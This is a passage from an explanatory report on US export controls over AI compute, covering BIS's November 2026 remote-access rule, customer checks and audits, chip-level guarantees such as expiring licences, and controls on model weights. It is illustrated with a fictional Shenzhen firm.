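Renting gives Ninth Harbour less than owning the servers would. It can't resell the chips, Tiram can cut it off in an afternoon, and Tiram can see roughly how hard the servers are working. A government could reasonably prefer that Chinese firms rent chips rather than smuggle them. But Ninth Harbour wanted the chips to train a model, and that model stays in Shenzhen after the contract ends.

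### From possession to use

BIS advised in January 2009, and again in 2014, that its rules did not cover renting out computing capacity, according to Legal 500's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule On Remote Access To Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). Meanwhile, its rules on possession became stricter, and in November 2023 it extended the licence requirement to Chinese-owned firms in other countries. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D5 and Macau* (2026) explains that BIS confirmed this in May 2026 because companies were unsure which rules still applied. A Malaysian subsidiary of Ninth Harbour therefore could not lawfully receive a server without a licence, but it could apparently rent access to one in a nearby data centre.

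National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) reports that Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became regular top-ten importers of advanced AI chips, far out of proportion to the size of their economies, as new data centres there sold computing time to China.

### The rule of November 2026

BIS tried to close this gap with an interim final rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). The rule took effect on 19 November 2026, before the public had commented on it, and BIS is accepting comments until 19 January 2027. The rule uses "super intelligence" (SI) instead of the usual "AI" because a presidential order changed the official term, so its "SI semiconductors" are AI chips.

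A company now needs a licence to export, re-export or transfer these chips if it has "knowledge" that they are going to a foreign data centre that provides, or will provide, more than 12 million total processing performance to certain companies. Those are companies that are headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo. Buchanan Ingersoll & Rooney's *Your Cloud Just Became A Border Crossing* (2026) counts 22 countries, including China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. BIS reviews applications case by case, so the rule is not a ban.

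The duty continues after the sale. BIS treats a change from a permitted to a prohibited use as an "in-country transfer", so Tiram would need a licence before Selat's contract began, even though the servers would not move. WilmerHale notes that this applies to whoever has the chips, including an operator that had no part in importing them. The seller must warn the buyer about this, according to a law firm alert in the National Law Review.

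Tiram may not know who owns Selat, but the rule gives it a reason to find out, because its suppliers now have to ask about its customers. A supplier must obtain information about the data centre's customer checks, including whether anyone from China or another listed country owns or controls any customer. If the data centre can't or won't answer, BIS presumes that the supplier knows of a prohibited use. This presumption removes the incentive not to ask, which a rule that depends on knowledge would otherwise create. Holland & Knight point out that BIS seems to want information about control as well as ownership, and control is harder to trace.

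The rule also covers work done for someone else. If Selat were an independent Singapore firm that trained models for Ninth Harbour, Tiram's supplier would still need a licence once it had reason to know this. The same applies if the customer provides AI models to a Chinese company. Read literally, the rule could cover a French developer that rents chips in Norway and sells its model to a manufacturer in Shanghai, although BIS may not intend that.

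Data centres that already provide this much compute to such companies have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence "or face future export restrictions". The threat of blocking future chip shipments is BIS's main leverage over a foreign operator, since the agency can't close a data centre in Johor.

The rule exempts compute that a data centre supplies only for "commercial recommender systems", the programs that choose which products or videos to show a user. The exemption applies only if the exporter reports the arrangement. BIS considers these systems a smaller threat to national security than other AI systems. A system must be designed and used exclusively for this purpose, and anything that generates new content does not qualify. A Chinese video app could therefore rent thousands of chips to rank its videos, but it would need a licence to train a chatbot on them.

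BIS added a separate licence requirement for advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where it sees a higher risk of diversion. The requirement applies however the buyer uses the chips, but buyers with a parent company in the United States are exempt if the supplier sends BIS monthly reports. Chips sent to the United Arab Emirates have their own licence requirement, with an exception for deals that involve only approved companies. An American cloud company can therefore bring chips into Johor without a licence, but it still needs one to rent more than the threshold amount to Ninth Harbour.

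### How many chips reach the threshold

Total processing performance (TPP) is the measure that also decides whether a chip falls under 3A090: trillions of operations per second times bits per operation. Here BIS adds it up across all the chips concerned. An H100 has a TPP of about 15,832, so the number of H100s needed to reach the threshold is

12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 = 757.96

The 758th chip therefore puts the total over the threshold. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) gives a matching figure of about 750 H100s, which it takes from TechCrunch. Tiram could rent out 94 eight-chip servers to Selat and stay under the threshold, but not 95.

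An older requirement may still apply below the threshold. BIS now says its 2023 rule already required a licence when a Chinese company was the main remote user of a data centre, meaning it used more than half of the compute. On that reading, a small data centre with 100 H100s needs a licence if it rents 60 of them to a Chinese firm, even though 60 chips are only 8% of the new threshold. Tiram's hall is large enough that 94 servers are 47% of the total, so Selat's contract would stay under both limits.

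The threshold of 757 H100s is plenty for running existing models but may be too few for training a new one. DePue's weak estimate for training DeepSeek's V4-Flash was 250 to 4,500 Blackwell chips. At roughly 2.5 H100s per Blackwell, the threshold is about 300 Blackwells, so the low end of his range fits under it and the high end is 15 times over. The threshold also limits capacity at any one time, not total computation. A customer with 750 H100s for a year gets as much computation as one with 9,000 for a month. A developer willing to wait could therefore train a fairly large model without a licence, though a year is a long time in this industry.

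BIS anticipated that operators might split a customer's work among several buildings, so it counts "linked data centers" as one if their networks let them share resources and workloads "as a unified whole", including over digital links. Tiram therefore can't avoid the rule by putting 60 servers in Johor and 60 in Penang and running them as one system. But Ninth Harbour could rent 700 chips from each of three unrelated cloud companies, and each company would see a customer below the threshold. If Ninth Harbour used its own software to join the three sites into one training system, the definition might cover them, but the companies might not know.

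It is less clear whether the compute rented by several Chinese customers is counted together. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) describes the threshold as compute for "a" restricted company, while WilmerHale's summary seems to add up the access of all such companies at a site. If ten unrelated Chinese customers rented 500 H100s each, a data centre would be far over the threshold if their access were added up and under it if each customer were counted separately. Morrison Foerster identify both the threshold and the way BIS adds up capacity as key issues for public comments.

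### The AI Diffusion Rule

The November rule also formally rescinded the AI Diffusion Rule, which the Biden administration published in January 2025. The Diffusion Rule tried to control how many advanced chips went to each country, rather than who used them there.

It would have required a licence to send such chips anywhere in the world, with exceptions for friendly countries and trusted companies. Exporters could have supplied 18 allies and partners, such as Japan, Germany and Taiwan, without one, according to Mondaq's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence "Diffusion" Rulemaking* (2025). China, Russia and other arms-embargoed countries would have got none. Dozens of other countries, including India, Israel, Poland and the United Arab Emirates, would each have had a cap on their total imports. Hughes Hubbard & Reed's *Navigating New US AI Controls* (2025) compares this with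 the Allied Powers' rationing system in the First World War.

Data-centre companies in the middle group could have avoided the national cap by getting approval from BIS. The largest approved operators, which could have built around the world under a single authorisation, would have had to keep at least 75% of their controlled chips in the United States and certain allied countries. Small buyers could have received up to 26.9 million TPP a year, or about 1,700 H100s, without a licence.

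BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* presented the exceptions as a way to make it easier to export to places that raised no security concerns. But the Semiconductor Industry Association (SIA, 2025) called the rule poorly calibrated and objected to country quotas on mainstream products "regardless of use case or cluster size". Foreign governments also protested, and the Trump administration never enforced the rule.

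The new rule partly addresses SIA's complaint, because it depends on the customer and the size of the cluster. WilmerHale still expects the 12 million threshold to affect more companies than the old allowance of 26.9 million would have. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because the old allowance limited what a buyer could import in a year without a licence, whoever its customers were, while the new threshold limits only what a data centre can rent to companies from listed countries.

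### What customer checks reveal

To comply, Tiram has to learn who Selat is and what it does with the servers. It can start by checking Selat's owners, directors, payment details and line of business. A furniture importer that wants 800 H100s, for example, should be asked why. The ownership tools that chip sellers can use would work here too.

Avellar and Grunewald rate this comparison of declared use with line of business as low in effectiveness and not invasive. In August 2026 they suggested that cloud companies might adopt it if cloud access came under export controls, and the controls were extended to cloud access three months later. The low rating seems right, because Selat would call itself an AI company, and AI companies are expected to rent AI chips. The fuller check on hidden owners, which they rate as medium, is more likely to find the connection to Ninth Harbour, if it is in any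 register.

These checks intrude little on privacy when they cover only the customer's own corporate records. They intrude more when Tiram has to ask who Selat's customers are, because a firm's customer list is a commercial secret and Tiram may be a competitor. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) warns that suppliers and operators may need this information and that existing contracts may not entitle them to it.

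As with chip sales, a single check can't reveal a later change of owner. Selat could also resell its computing time to another firm. Tiram would have to repeat the check, forbid resale in the contract, and get other evidence that Selat was complying.

### What an audit of capacity reveals

An outside auditor could determine how much computing power a cloud company gave each customer. Avellar and Grunewald call this a compute provisioning audit and rate it as new, moderately effective and relatively invasive.

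The auditor could start by comparing the computing time Tiram can supply with the time it invoices. Its 1,600 chips can supply 1,600 × 720 = 1,152,000 chip-hours in a 30-day month. Suppose its invoices add up to 900,000. The missing 252,000 chip-hours equal 350 chips running all month. Those chips may have sat idle, or Tiram may have rented them to someone it left out of its records. The electricity bill would help to show which, because busy chips draw much more power than idle ones. According to The Vanguard USA, Malaysia's trade minister said in November that data centres there will have to disclose their chip imports and power use, so Malaysian officials may soon have some of the numbers for this test.

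An audit would catch a cloud company that hides a large customer or understates how much it rents to one. It would not show that Selat belongs to Ninth Harbour, since the invoice is made out to Selat. It would also miss a customer who rents 700 chips from each of three companies, unless one auditor, or BIS, could compare all three companies' accounts.

That comparison makes the privacy risk serious. A central record of who rents how much, and when, would reveal every AI developer's plans to anyone who could read it. A start-up that suddenly triples its rented capacity is probably about to train a new model, and its rivals would pay to know. Reporting only customers from listed countries, or only those above some size, would reduce the exposure. But the first limit would miss a Chinese customer that hid its nationality, and the second would again miss a customer that split its orders.

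### What the workload reveals

A cloud company can often tell what kind of work a customer is doing without reading the customer's data. Training a large model usually keeps hundreds or thousands of chips busy together for weeks. The servers exchange large amounts of data at regular intervals and periodically save a copy of the unfinished model. In contrast, when a finished model is served to the public, small groups of chips work independently, and demand rises and falls with the time of day.

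Tiram could measure power use, network traffic and the number of chips in each job, and use a machine-learning program to classify the patterns. If Selat had claimed to be running a customer-service chatbot, six weeks of steady load on 800 chips would be inconsistent with that. Tiram could also add up each customer's chip-hours over a year to find customers that stay under a capacity limit but use a lot of computing over time. Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence already collects some of the same data.

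This would be especially useful for the recommender exemption, because somebody has to establish that the customer uses the chips "exclusively" for recommendations. But the method may be least reliable there. Companies also train recommenders on large clusters, and some newer recommenders use the same type of neural network as chatbots, so training either one could look the same from outside. A video app could also use the same chips to train its recommender on weekdays and a chatbot at weekends.

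Monitoring workloads is more intrusive than auditing accounts. It can reveal when a company is training a model, roughly how large the model is and whether a run has failed. Some of the biggest cloud companies develop AI models themselves, so they would be collecting this information about their competitors. A rule could limit the data to a few totals, such as the largest job and the chip-hours used, and forbid the cloud company to use them for anything other than enforcement. Modern chips can keep a customer's data encrypted while processing it, which would protect the contents but leave patterns of use visible.

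A customer who expects monitoring can disguise a training run by breaking it into smaller jobs, pausing it at irregular times or running useless calculations alongside it. These methods all waste rented time, but nobody has shown how much that would cost. Workload patterns also never identify who is behind the work. A training run for a Malaysian university looks the same as one for Ninth Harbour. Tiram would need workload data to detect a training run and ownership records to know whose it was.

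### Reactions to the rule

Lawyers for the industry have focused on whether BIS has the power to do this. Congress has considered but not passed a Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export control law to cloud access. WilmerHale points out that BIS had argued for the bill, apparently because it thought existing law was not enough. BIS now says it is regulating the use of a chip, as it has long done with other goods. That argument is respectable for new exports, where the seller has to consider what the buyer will do. It is weaker for Tiram, because a court would have to accept that an operator "transfers" a server by leaving it in its rack and renting it to someone else.

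The government may also be divided over the rule. The press release from BIS (2026) describes it as written "by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council, which is unusual wording for an agency to use about its own rule. WilmerHale reads this as a sign of disagreement over whether to issue it.

BIS's claim about the past has drawn more criticism. It maintains that renting most of a data centre to a Chinese company has needed a licence since 2023, and it advises companies that did so without one to report themselves. Morrison Foerster calls its assertions about earlier deployments "contestable", and the toaster article in the National Law Review mocks them. The objection has merit, because BIS's published advice had indicated the opposite for more than a decade. An operator that relied on that advice must now either report itself for something it thought was legal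 or risk enforcement.

Domestic data-centre companies in the five newly listed countries will have to wait for licences, while American competitors in the same industrial park will not. BIS also says it will watch for countries that tolerate evasion and may respond with import restrictions or tighter chip controls. Malaysia's plan to make data centres disclose imports and power use came just before the rule, so it wasn't a response, but Malaysia can still cite it to Washington. The Emirates' experience suggests that governments can gain by bargaining. Commerce announced easier terms for the Emirates in July, according to the BIS website (2026), and the new rule exempts deals among approved companies there.

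On the other side, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) reports that some experts want much tighter limits on global chip sales. They could criticise the rule on several points. It allows every data centre to rent hundreds of H100s to Chinese firms without asking BIS, which can also license more. It applies to chips that leave the United States, so it does not appear to stop a Chinese company from renting chips in Virginia. Finding a customer who splits its orders would take the kind of investigator that BIS is short of.

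However, a stricter rule would make smuggling more attractive. The toaster article asks why anyone would bother to smuggle chips into China when renting them nearby seemed to be legal. If BIS enforces the new rule well, Ninth Harbour has a stronger reason to go back to Pasir Lima and its 400 servers, though a location check at least has some chance of finding those.

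## Hardware that enforces limits by itself

A location check could show officials that Pasir Lima's 400 servers had left Johor, but the servers would work just as well in Shenzhen. Some engineers therefore want to build limits into AI chips, so that a smuggled chip stops, slows down or can't do certain kinds of work. AI is again the restricted item, but the limits themselves need only cryptography and electronics, not AI.

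Features built into a chip can either report on the chip or enforce limits on it. A reporting chip signs statements about itself, such as where it is or how much computing it has done, and keeps working whatever the statements contain. Somebody then has to act on the report, usually by refusing to sell the owner more chips, which doesn't deter a front company that its owners plan to abandon. An enforcing chip applies the limit itself, even if nobody finds the smuggler.

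Petrie and Aarne (2025) explain in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* that a chip that enforces limits needs stronger physical protection than one that only reports. A reporting chip can sit in a tamper-evident case, which shows an inspector whether somebody has opened it. An enforcing chip needs a tamper-responsive case, which disables the chip before an attacker can remove the limit.

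### Licences that expire

An off-switch that relied on a "stop" message would be easy to defeat, because the owner controls what reaches the chip and can block the message. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025), in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, conclude that the only reliable remote off-switch is a permission that runs out. It could work like this:

1. The chip generates a random number, and its owner sends the number to a licensing authority.
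2. The authority signs a licence that contains the number and an allowance, such as 90 days of use.
3. The chip checks the signature against a key that the maker built into it, then starts counting down.
4. When the allowance reaches zero, the chip stops or slows down until it receives a new licence.

The owner can carry the licence to the chip by any means, so the method also works for computers kept off the internet.

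Suppose Pasir Lima's servers get 90-day licences when they arrive in late March, and officials discover in May that the servers have gone. The officials refuse to renew the licences, and the servers stop in late June. But if officials discover nothing, Pasir Lima can keep applying for renewals on behalf of Ninth Harbour. The authority therefore needs evidence before it renews, such as a recent location check. A chip that never answers a location check would then lose its licence, instead of just giving officials a lead. An honest owner with a bad connection could lose its licences the same way. Shorter licences would give smugglers less time, but all customers would depend on the authority more often.

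An unlicensed chip could slow down instead of stopping completely. Under a RAND proposal, it would run at 1% of its normal speed, so Pasir Lima's 3,200 chips would do the work of 32. Petrie and colleagues suggest that chips could always be allowed to do harmless work, such as running approved models or working in small groups. Any mistake in that permanent allowance would be hard to correct, because owners would have no reason to install a stricter version.

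Some of the necessary parts already exist. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, notes that Nvidia's H100 has keys installed at the factory, runs start-up software only if it has a valid signature, and can sign reports about its own state. Nvidia built these features for cloud customers who share machines, and the features don't protect the chip from an owner who attacks it physically. Petrie and Aarne think that a firmware update (a change to the chip's low-level software) might add simple licensing to existing chips. The manufacturer would have to help, because the chips accept only firmware that it has signed.

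James Petrie has also designed a stronger version, which scatters thousands of small security blocks across a new chip. Each block checks licences independently and controls a circuit that the chip needs. With 10,000 blocks of 40,000 transistors each, the design would use 400 million of the H100's 80 billion transistors, or 0.5%. Ansari doubts that 40,000 transistors leave enough room for defences against physical attack. Blocks five times as large would still use only 2.5%, so space is probably not the main obstacle. Intel already sells processors with features that customers unlock with a licence, which shows that such locks can work commercially. But an Intel customer has much less to gain from breaking the lock than a government that wants AI chips.

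### Limits on how many chips can be linked

Another kind of limit restricts how many chips can work together, whoever owns them. It would hinder training much more than running a finished model. In training, thousands of chips constantly exchange results, whereas a small group of chips can run a finished model while exchanging only text with its users. RAND researchers have proposed fixing each chip's group, or pod, in advance, with fast links inside the pod and slow links outside it. According to Ansari, BIS once asked for comments on limiting links outside the pod to less than 1 gigabyte (GB) a second.

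Suppose, with invented numbers, that hardware limits a pod of 128 chips to exchanging 1 GB a second with the outside. Sending users 100,000 tokens (word fragments) a second, at 4 bytes each, takes 0.4 MB a second, far below the limit. But if the pod joins others to train a model with 100 billion weights of 2 bytes each, it has to exchange 200 GB each time the pods combine their results, which takes at least 200 seconds. In ordinary training, pods combine results after every step, perhaps every few seconds, so the limit would make training impractically slow.

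Some newer training methods combine results far less often. Ansari cites the INTELLECT-1 project, which did so once every 38 minutes. At that rate, the 200-second exchange would add less than 9% to the training time. Start-ups had used such methods for models with up to 10 billion weights, but it was unclear whether they would work for the largest models. If they do, limits on linking will be much less useful.

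Scher and Thiergart consider these limits promising and think they need only minor changes to existing technology. Their version relies on inspectors who can enter a data centre and monitor the chips. Ansari agrees that limits on a data centre's external network could come soon, but considers limits inside the chip speculative. Only limits inside the chip would still work after smugglers moved the chip to Shenzhen.

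Limits on linking chips would also leave Ninth Harbour free to run published models in each pod. They could hurt scientists, because weather and molecular simulations need fast links between many chips. Ansari found no analysis of which limit would stop the training of leading models but still allow these simulations.

### Flexible guarantees

Expiring licences and linking limits each build a particular rule into the chip. A flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or flexHEG, would let people change the rules later. Petrie and colleagues describe a small "guarantee processor" that sits between the AI chip and the outside world and can read and encrypt everything that goes in or out. A sealed enclosure surrounds both processors and their memory. If somebody breaks in, the enclosure wipes the secret keys and can blow tiny fuses that ruin the AI chip. A separate circuit would control this response,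 so nobody could trigger it remotely.

The device could report, enforce, or both. Depending on the design, the chip's owner or a group of governments could approve new rules. To keep the rules current, the processor could block the chip unless the owner installed an update about every three months.

This could help against a customer that stays under the November rule's threshold by splitting its work among three cloud companies. The guarantee processors would attach a signed receipt to the unfinished model showing how much computing had gone into it. If the first two companies' chips contributed 40 units each and the limit was 100, the third company's chips would stop after 20 more. The companies wouldn't have to compare customer lists, and officials would only need to learn whether the total was within the limit.

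The method fails if one of the three companies uses chips without the device. A developer could also train several smaller models separately and combine them into one system, and the processors could not easily detect this. Petrie and colleagues expect this workaround to weaken the limits but not make them useless, because the combined system should perform worse than a single large model.

The processor also can't determine what a calculation is for. Looking for weaknesses in a computer system involves the same work whether the user wants to repair them or exploit them. The processor can't determine who owns Selat either.

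David Dalrymple's original idea was for chips that would apply agreed rules without reporting their location or activity to any authority. He and his co-authors now think early versions can't achieve this, because some rules are too vague for a chip to check and nobody could justify complete trust in a new device. Inspectors would need to visit the chips, which would require a register of their owners and locations.

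Petrie and Aarne divide the development work into the enclosure, the processor, a reliable log of what the chips compute, and programs that check the log against the rules. Their estimates for the four parts add up to roughly 40 to 90 person-years, and they suggest a budget of $10 million to $100 million. The upper figure equals the price of the order in the invented Pasir Lima example. They would put the guarantee processor in the network card, because these cards carry the traffic between servers and outside companies can already supply them. A prototype that measures a chip's power use exists, but Ansari found in April 2026 that nobody had yet manufactured the full design or tested it against physical attack.

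### How ready the designs are

Ansari rated 20 mechanisms on a four-point scale. A "near-term" mechanism needs engineering but no basic research, one that "requires R&D" is plausible but has no working prototype, and nobody has a clear plan for building a "speculative" one. None of the designs in this table received the top rating, "currently deployable".

| Design | Stage reached | Ansari's rating | Estimated time |
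|---|---|---|---|
| Expiring licence enforced by the chip | Proposal, with some parts in existing products | Requires R&D | 1.5 to 4 years to develop, then 4 years to spread |
| Linking limit inside the chip | Proposal | Speculative | No estimate |
| Linking limit on the data centre's network | Proposal that uses existing equipment | Near-term | No estimate |
| Flexible guarantee | Prototype of one measurement | Requires R&D | 2 to 4 years if easy to add to existing chips, otherwise 3.7 to 7.9 years |

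These ratings are one researcher's judgement of the published literature, and chip companies or intelligence agencies may have made more progress in secret. The time estimates are not fully independent, because Onni Aarne co-wrote both the study that Ansari uses for licences and the study that gives the figures for flexible guarantees.

Petrie and Aarne's longer estimate for flexible guarantees has two parts. Manufacturers would need one to four years to add the hardware to their designs. After the new chips went on sale, older ones would take another 2.7 to 3.9 years to stop mattering for the most advanced AI development. If manufacturers started in January 2027, the change would be complete between late 2030 and late 2034. Ansari estimates that governments will lose their leverage over chip production sometime between about 2032 and 2036, as manufacturing spreads to more countries. The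 change could therefore come too late, even if manufacturers started next month.

Scher and Thiergart were more optimistic in November 2024. Assuming strong political support, they thought engineers could design and test one version in less than two years and then fit it to existing chips. Seventeen months later, Ansari found no working version.

### Chips already sold

Built-in limits don't affect chips that lack them, including the hundreds of thousands that Epoch estimates smugglers had taken to China by the end of 2025. As with location checks, smugglers would have no reason to install an update that added the feature. A new limit would also make the old, unrestricted chips more attractive.

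Aarne and Petrie suggest using manufacturers' sales records to take a census of existing chips, then recalling chips so that technicians can add the new hardware to some of them. They expect the census to find most chips, because a few large companies own the majority and keep them in big data centres. They would exempt gaming chips, which are too widely scattered to recall.

Old chips matter less as newer ones become faster, but this decline is probably slower in China than Petrie and Aarne's estimate suggests. A company that can't buy the latest chips has good reason to keep its old ones. Old chips also remain useful for running published models long after they are too slow to train new ones.

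### A state that holds the chips

Ansari thinks existing techniques can stop a company that wants to avoid a rule, if the manufacturer uses them properly. A well-funded criminal group could attack the electronics of selected chips. A state with specialised laboratories could take a chip apart and study everything in it. Ansari argues that even a state can't afford to attack thousands of chips one by one.

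That is true only if the attacker has to repeat the work for every chip. The cost is

cost per chip = one-off cost of finding a way in ÷ number of chips unlocked + cost of unlocking each chip

Suppose, with invented numbers, that finding a flaw costs $20 million and using it costs $100 per chip. For Pasir Lima's 3,200 chips, the attack would cost $6,350 per chip. For the 280,000 chips that Epoch thinks smugglers moved in 2025, it would cost about $171 per chip, which adds little to their price. If every chip instead needed $20,000 of laboratory work, buying more chips wouldn't lower the cost per chip. Designers therefore have to ensure that breaking one chip doesn't make it easier to break the next. Petrie and Aarne warn that this is difficult if all the chips rely on a shared secret, because the secret only has to leak once.

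IBM and Private Machines already sell small tamper-responsive security processors with the highest US government rating for physical protection. Nobody has publicly broken the current models, although researchers broke an older IBM one. It is unclear how well they would withstand an attack by a government. An enclosure for an AI chip would also have to let out far more heat than these devices do.

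Ansari recommends aiming for tamper evidence, the standard that nuclear inspectors use, because perfect protection is unrealistic. Tamper evidence would suit a licensed data centre in Malaysia, where an inspector can examine the seals. It wouldn't help with servers in Shenzhen that no American inspector can visit, so export controls on a hostile state need tamper-responsive enclosures, which are harder to build.

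### A buyer that suspects an off-switch

In the summer of 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, summoned Nvidia over the H20 chip. CPO Magazine's *Nvidia Denies Chinese Accusations of Backdoor "Kill Switch" in AI Chips* reports that the regulator demanded documentation of an alleged backdoor. The regulator claimed that American experts had revealed that Nvidia's chips could track their own location and be shut down remotely.

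Nvidia's chief security officer, David Reber, replied that August in a blog post titled *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*. He is a former US government cybersecurity official, according to MLex's *Nvidia defends GPU security again after China summons over alleged backdoors* (2025). Reber wrote: "NVIDIA GPUs do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors." He was also addressing Americans who wanted to require such features. His post lists medical scanners, air-traffic radar and self-driving cars among the machines that use Nvidia's processors. He cited as a warning the Clipper Chip, a 1990s American encryption chip that gave the government a way to read messages.

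Reber's denial is clear, but Chinese buyers can't easily check it because Nvidia's designs are secret. Nvidia also had sales to protect. Part of his argument is about hidden controls that work without the user's consent, which needn't apply to an expiring licence that is public and part of the sales contract. Many of the machines on his list also use processors that a rule for data-centre AI chips needn't cover. But an expiring licence would still act as an off-switch, even if it were public. Even if the H20 contained no off-switch, a Chinese buyer of a licensed chip would have to assume that Washington might stop renewing the licence during a dispute.

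Other importers have the same reason to worry, which is why Ansari rates remote shutdown as politically speculative. A central authority would also be a target for attack. Someone who stole its signing key could license smuggled chips. If the authority stopped working for long enough, lawful data centres would shut down too.

Sharing control of chip licences between governments solves only part of the problem. If a chip accepts a licence from any one of three governments, Washington can't shut it down alone, but any of the three can keep a smuggled chip running. If the chip needs licences from all three, any one of them can shut it down. Requiring two of the three prevents a single government from doing either, but buyers still have to trust that two governments won't jointly shut down their chips.

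### Whose trust each control needs

When the United States makes a limit on a chip a condition of sale, only the American side has to believe that the limit works. A buyer who distrusts the chip can still buy it or choose another supplier. Aarne and Petrie make this point about export controls, but add that openness about the mechanism would help sales. A seller that ignores buyers' suspicions could lose customers to Chinese chipmakers, whose products have no American limits.

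A treaty that restricts everyone's chips requires more trust. China would need to believe that the limits on American chips work, and that the mechanism in its own chips has no hidden functions. The United States would need to believe the same about China's chips. Each side would have to trust the design, the factory and every later update.

Aarne and Petrie suggest joint oversight of production, with random tests of finished devices. If inspectors test one device in 1,000 and a factory has secretly altered 1,000 of them, the chance that at least one altered device is in the sample is

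1 − 0.999^1,000 = 63%

The inspectors would still have to recognise the alteration. Allocating devices to customers at random would also make it hard for a country to get the altered ones for itself. Each bloc could build the enclosures for the other's chips, since neither would want to give its rival an enclosure that was easy to open.

Enforcement can also make a treaty less stable than reporting would. If changes to the limits need every member's approval, a country that secretly finds a way around them can block any change, leaving its rivals restricted while its own chips run freely. If the chips only reported, the other members could stop complying as soon as they noticed the violation. Aarne and Petrie think the mere possibility of this could make enforced rules unacceptable to many major states.

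## Model weights, distillation and open release: AI that crosses borders without chips

A limit built into a chip can't stop a finished model from spreading, because a model is a file. Ninth Harbour, the fictional Shenzhen firm, might not need to train a leading model itself. It could steal the weights of someone else's model, train its own model on the answers of a better one, or download weights that a developer has published. In this section AI models are the restricted item, but developers also use AI as a tool to find accounts that harvest a model's answers.

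### Weights as goods

The time needed to send a model's weights over a network is

time = number of weights × bits per weight ÷ bits the connection carries per second

A model with a trillion weights, or parameters, stored at one byte (8 bits) each takes up one terabyte. A one-gigabit connection carries a billion bits a second, so it can transfer the file in 8,000 seconds, or about 2.2 hours. At two bytes per weight, the transfer takes 4.4 hours. A terabyte fits on a memory card smaller than a postage stamp. Pasir Lima's 400 servers had to pass through customs in Malaysia and Hong Kong, but a file transfer doesn't go through customs.

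Copying weights also leaves the original in place. A chip registry can show that 50,000 chips are missing, because a chip in Shenzhen can't also be in Johor. But a developer can't tell whether someone else has its weights by checking that it still has them. And if investigators find and delete a stolen copy, they can't know whether it was the only one.

### The American control on weights

In January 2025 the United States tried to control weights anyway, with entry 4E091 in the AI Diffusion Rule. Trade Compliance Resource Hub's *U.S. Tightens Controls on Advanced Computing Chips and Global AI Diffusion* (2025) explains that the entry covered the weights of models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Exporters would have needed a licence to send them anywhere in the world, and BIS would have refused applications by default.

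That threshold is high. An H100 performs about 990 trillion 16-bit operations a second. Assuming a training run achieves 40% of that speed, 10^26 operations would take about 32,500 H100s running for 90 days. A data centre can now rent 757 H100s to a Chinese company without reaching the limit in the November 2026 rule, and that many would need more than ten years.

BIS applied the control only to certain closed-weight models, whose developers keep the weights to themselves. It would mostly have affected the developers' own plans, such as copying weights to a data centre in Johor to serve Asian customers faster, because anyone stealing weights was unlikely to apply for a licence. The training-compute threshold could also have missed distilled models, which take much less computation to train.

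In May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced it would drop the whole Diffusion Rule. The Commerce Department argued that the requirements "would have stifled American innovation" and burdened companies, according to the Star Tribune's *Trump administration rescinds curbs on AI chip exports to foreign markets*. Mondaq's *Trump Administration Charts New Path On AI Export Controls* reports that the administration also thought the rule would harm diplomatic relations.

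BIS removed 4E091 from the regulations on 19 November 2026, describing the change as formalising its 2025 decision. According to Holland & Knight, it also removed the related foreign direct product rule, which had extended the control to some weights produced abroad with American technology. The stated reasons apply to the Diffusion Rule as a whole, which was mostly about chips, so they don't settle whether a control on weights alone would have been worth keeping.

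### What the international lists cover

Other countries' controls mostly follow shared lists, such as the Wassenaar Arrangement's, which governments wrote for machines and the information needed to build them. In a 2026 paper for SIPRI, Kolja Brockmann concludes that it is open to interpretation whether these lists cover AI algorithms, training data and models.

A model can count as software or as technology. The lists control software if an entry describes it, or if someone "specially designed or modified" it for a controlled item. They control technology, which includes technical data, only if it is "required" for a controlled item to reach the performance that puts it on the list. A model trained to steer a missile accurately enough to meet a listed threshold may well be "required". A general programming assistant that the missile's engineer uses probably isn't, even if it saves her months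 of work.

Brockmann's approach is to look for signs of purpose at each stage of development:

| What someone sends abroad | Likely position | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Basic learning algorithm | Usually outside the lists | It has too many uses to be "required" for one item |
| Raw training data | Usually outside | It enables nothing in particular |
| Data that someone selected and labelled for a military task | Possibly inside | The choices reveal the model's purpose |
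| Model trained for a controlled item | Possibly inside | It may enable the controlled performance |
| General-purpose model | Often outside | Nobody designed it for one item |
| Anything already in the public domain | Generally exempt | The lists exclude public information |

Arms makers often collect and label their own data, which makes the military cases easier to recognise. The general-purpose models that most worry American officials are the hardest to fit into this scheme. Brockmann thinks controlling every transfer of widely useful models would seriously disrupt AI development and trade.

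Governments can also use catch-all controls, which restrict unlisted items based on how they will be used. These cover uses in nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, and military uses in countries under a United Nations arms embargo. The UN has no arms embargo on China, so the military rule would not cover a general-purpose model sent to a Chinese arms maker unless a government's own rules went further.

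Compliance is a problem even where the rules are clear, because some researchers don't realise that emailing a model to a colleague abroad can make them exporters. Brockmann suggests that governments state which military uses of AI should trigger controls, such as fully autonomous weapons. He also suggests wider military end-use controls for high-risk destinations and new control-list entries, with measurable thresholds, for sensitive products like facial recognition systems. These changes would help a licensing officer assess a targeting system, but they would do little to control a chatbot that writes good code.

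### Theft

Stealing weights is a crime under American laws against computer intrusion and trade secret theft, whether or not the weights are on a control list. Prosecutors would need another government to extradite the suspect, as with chip smugglers, and a conviction wouldn't get the weights back.

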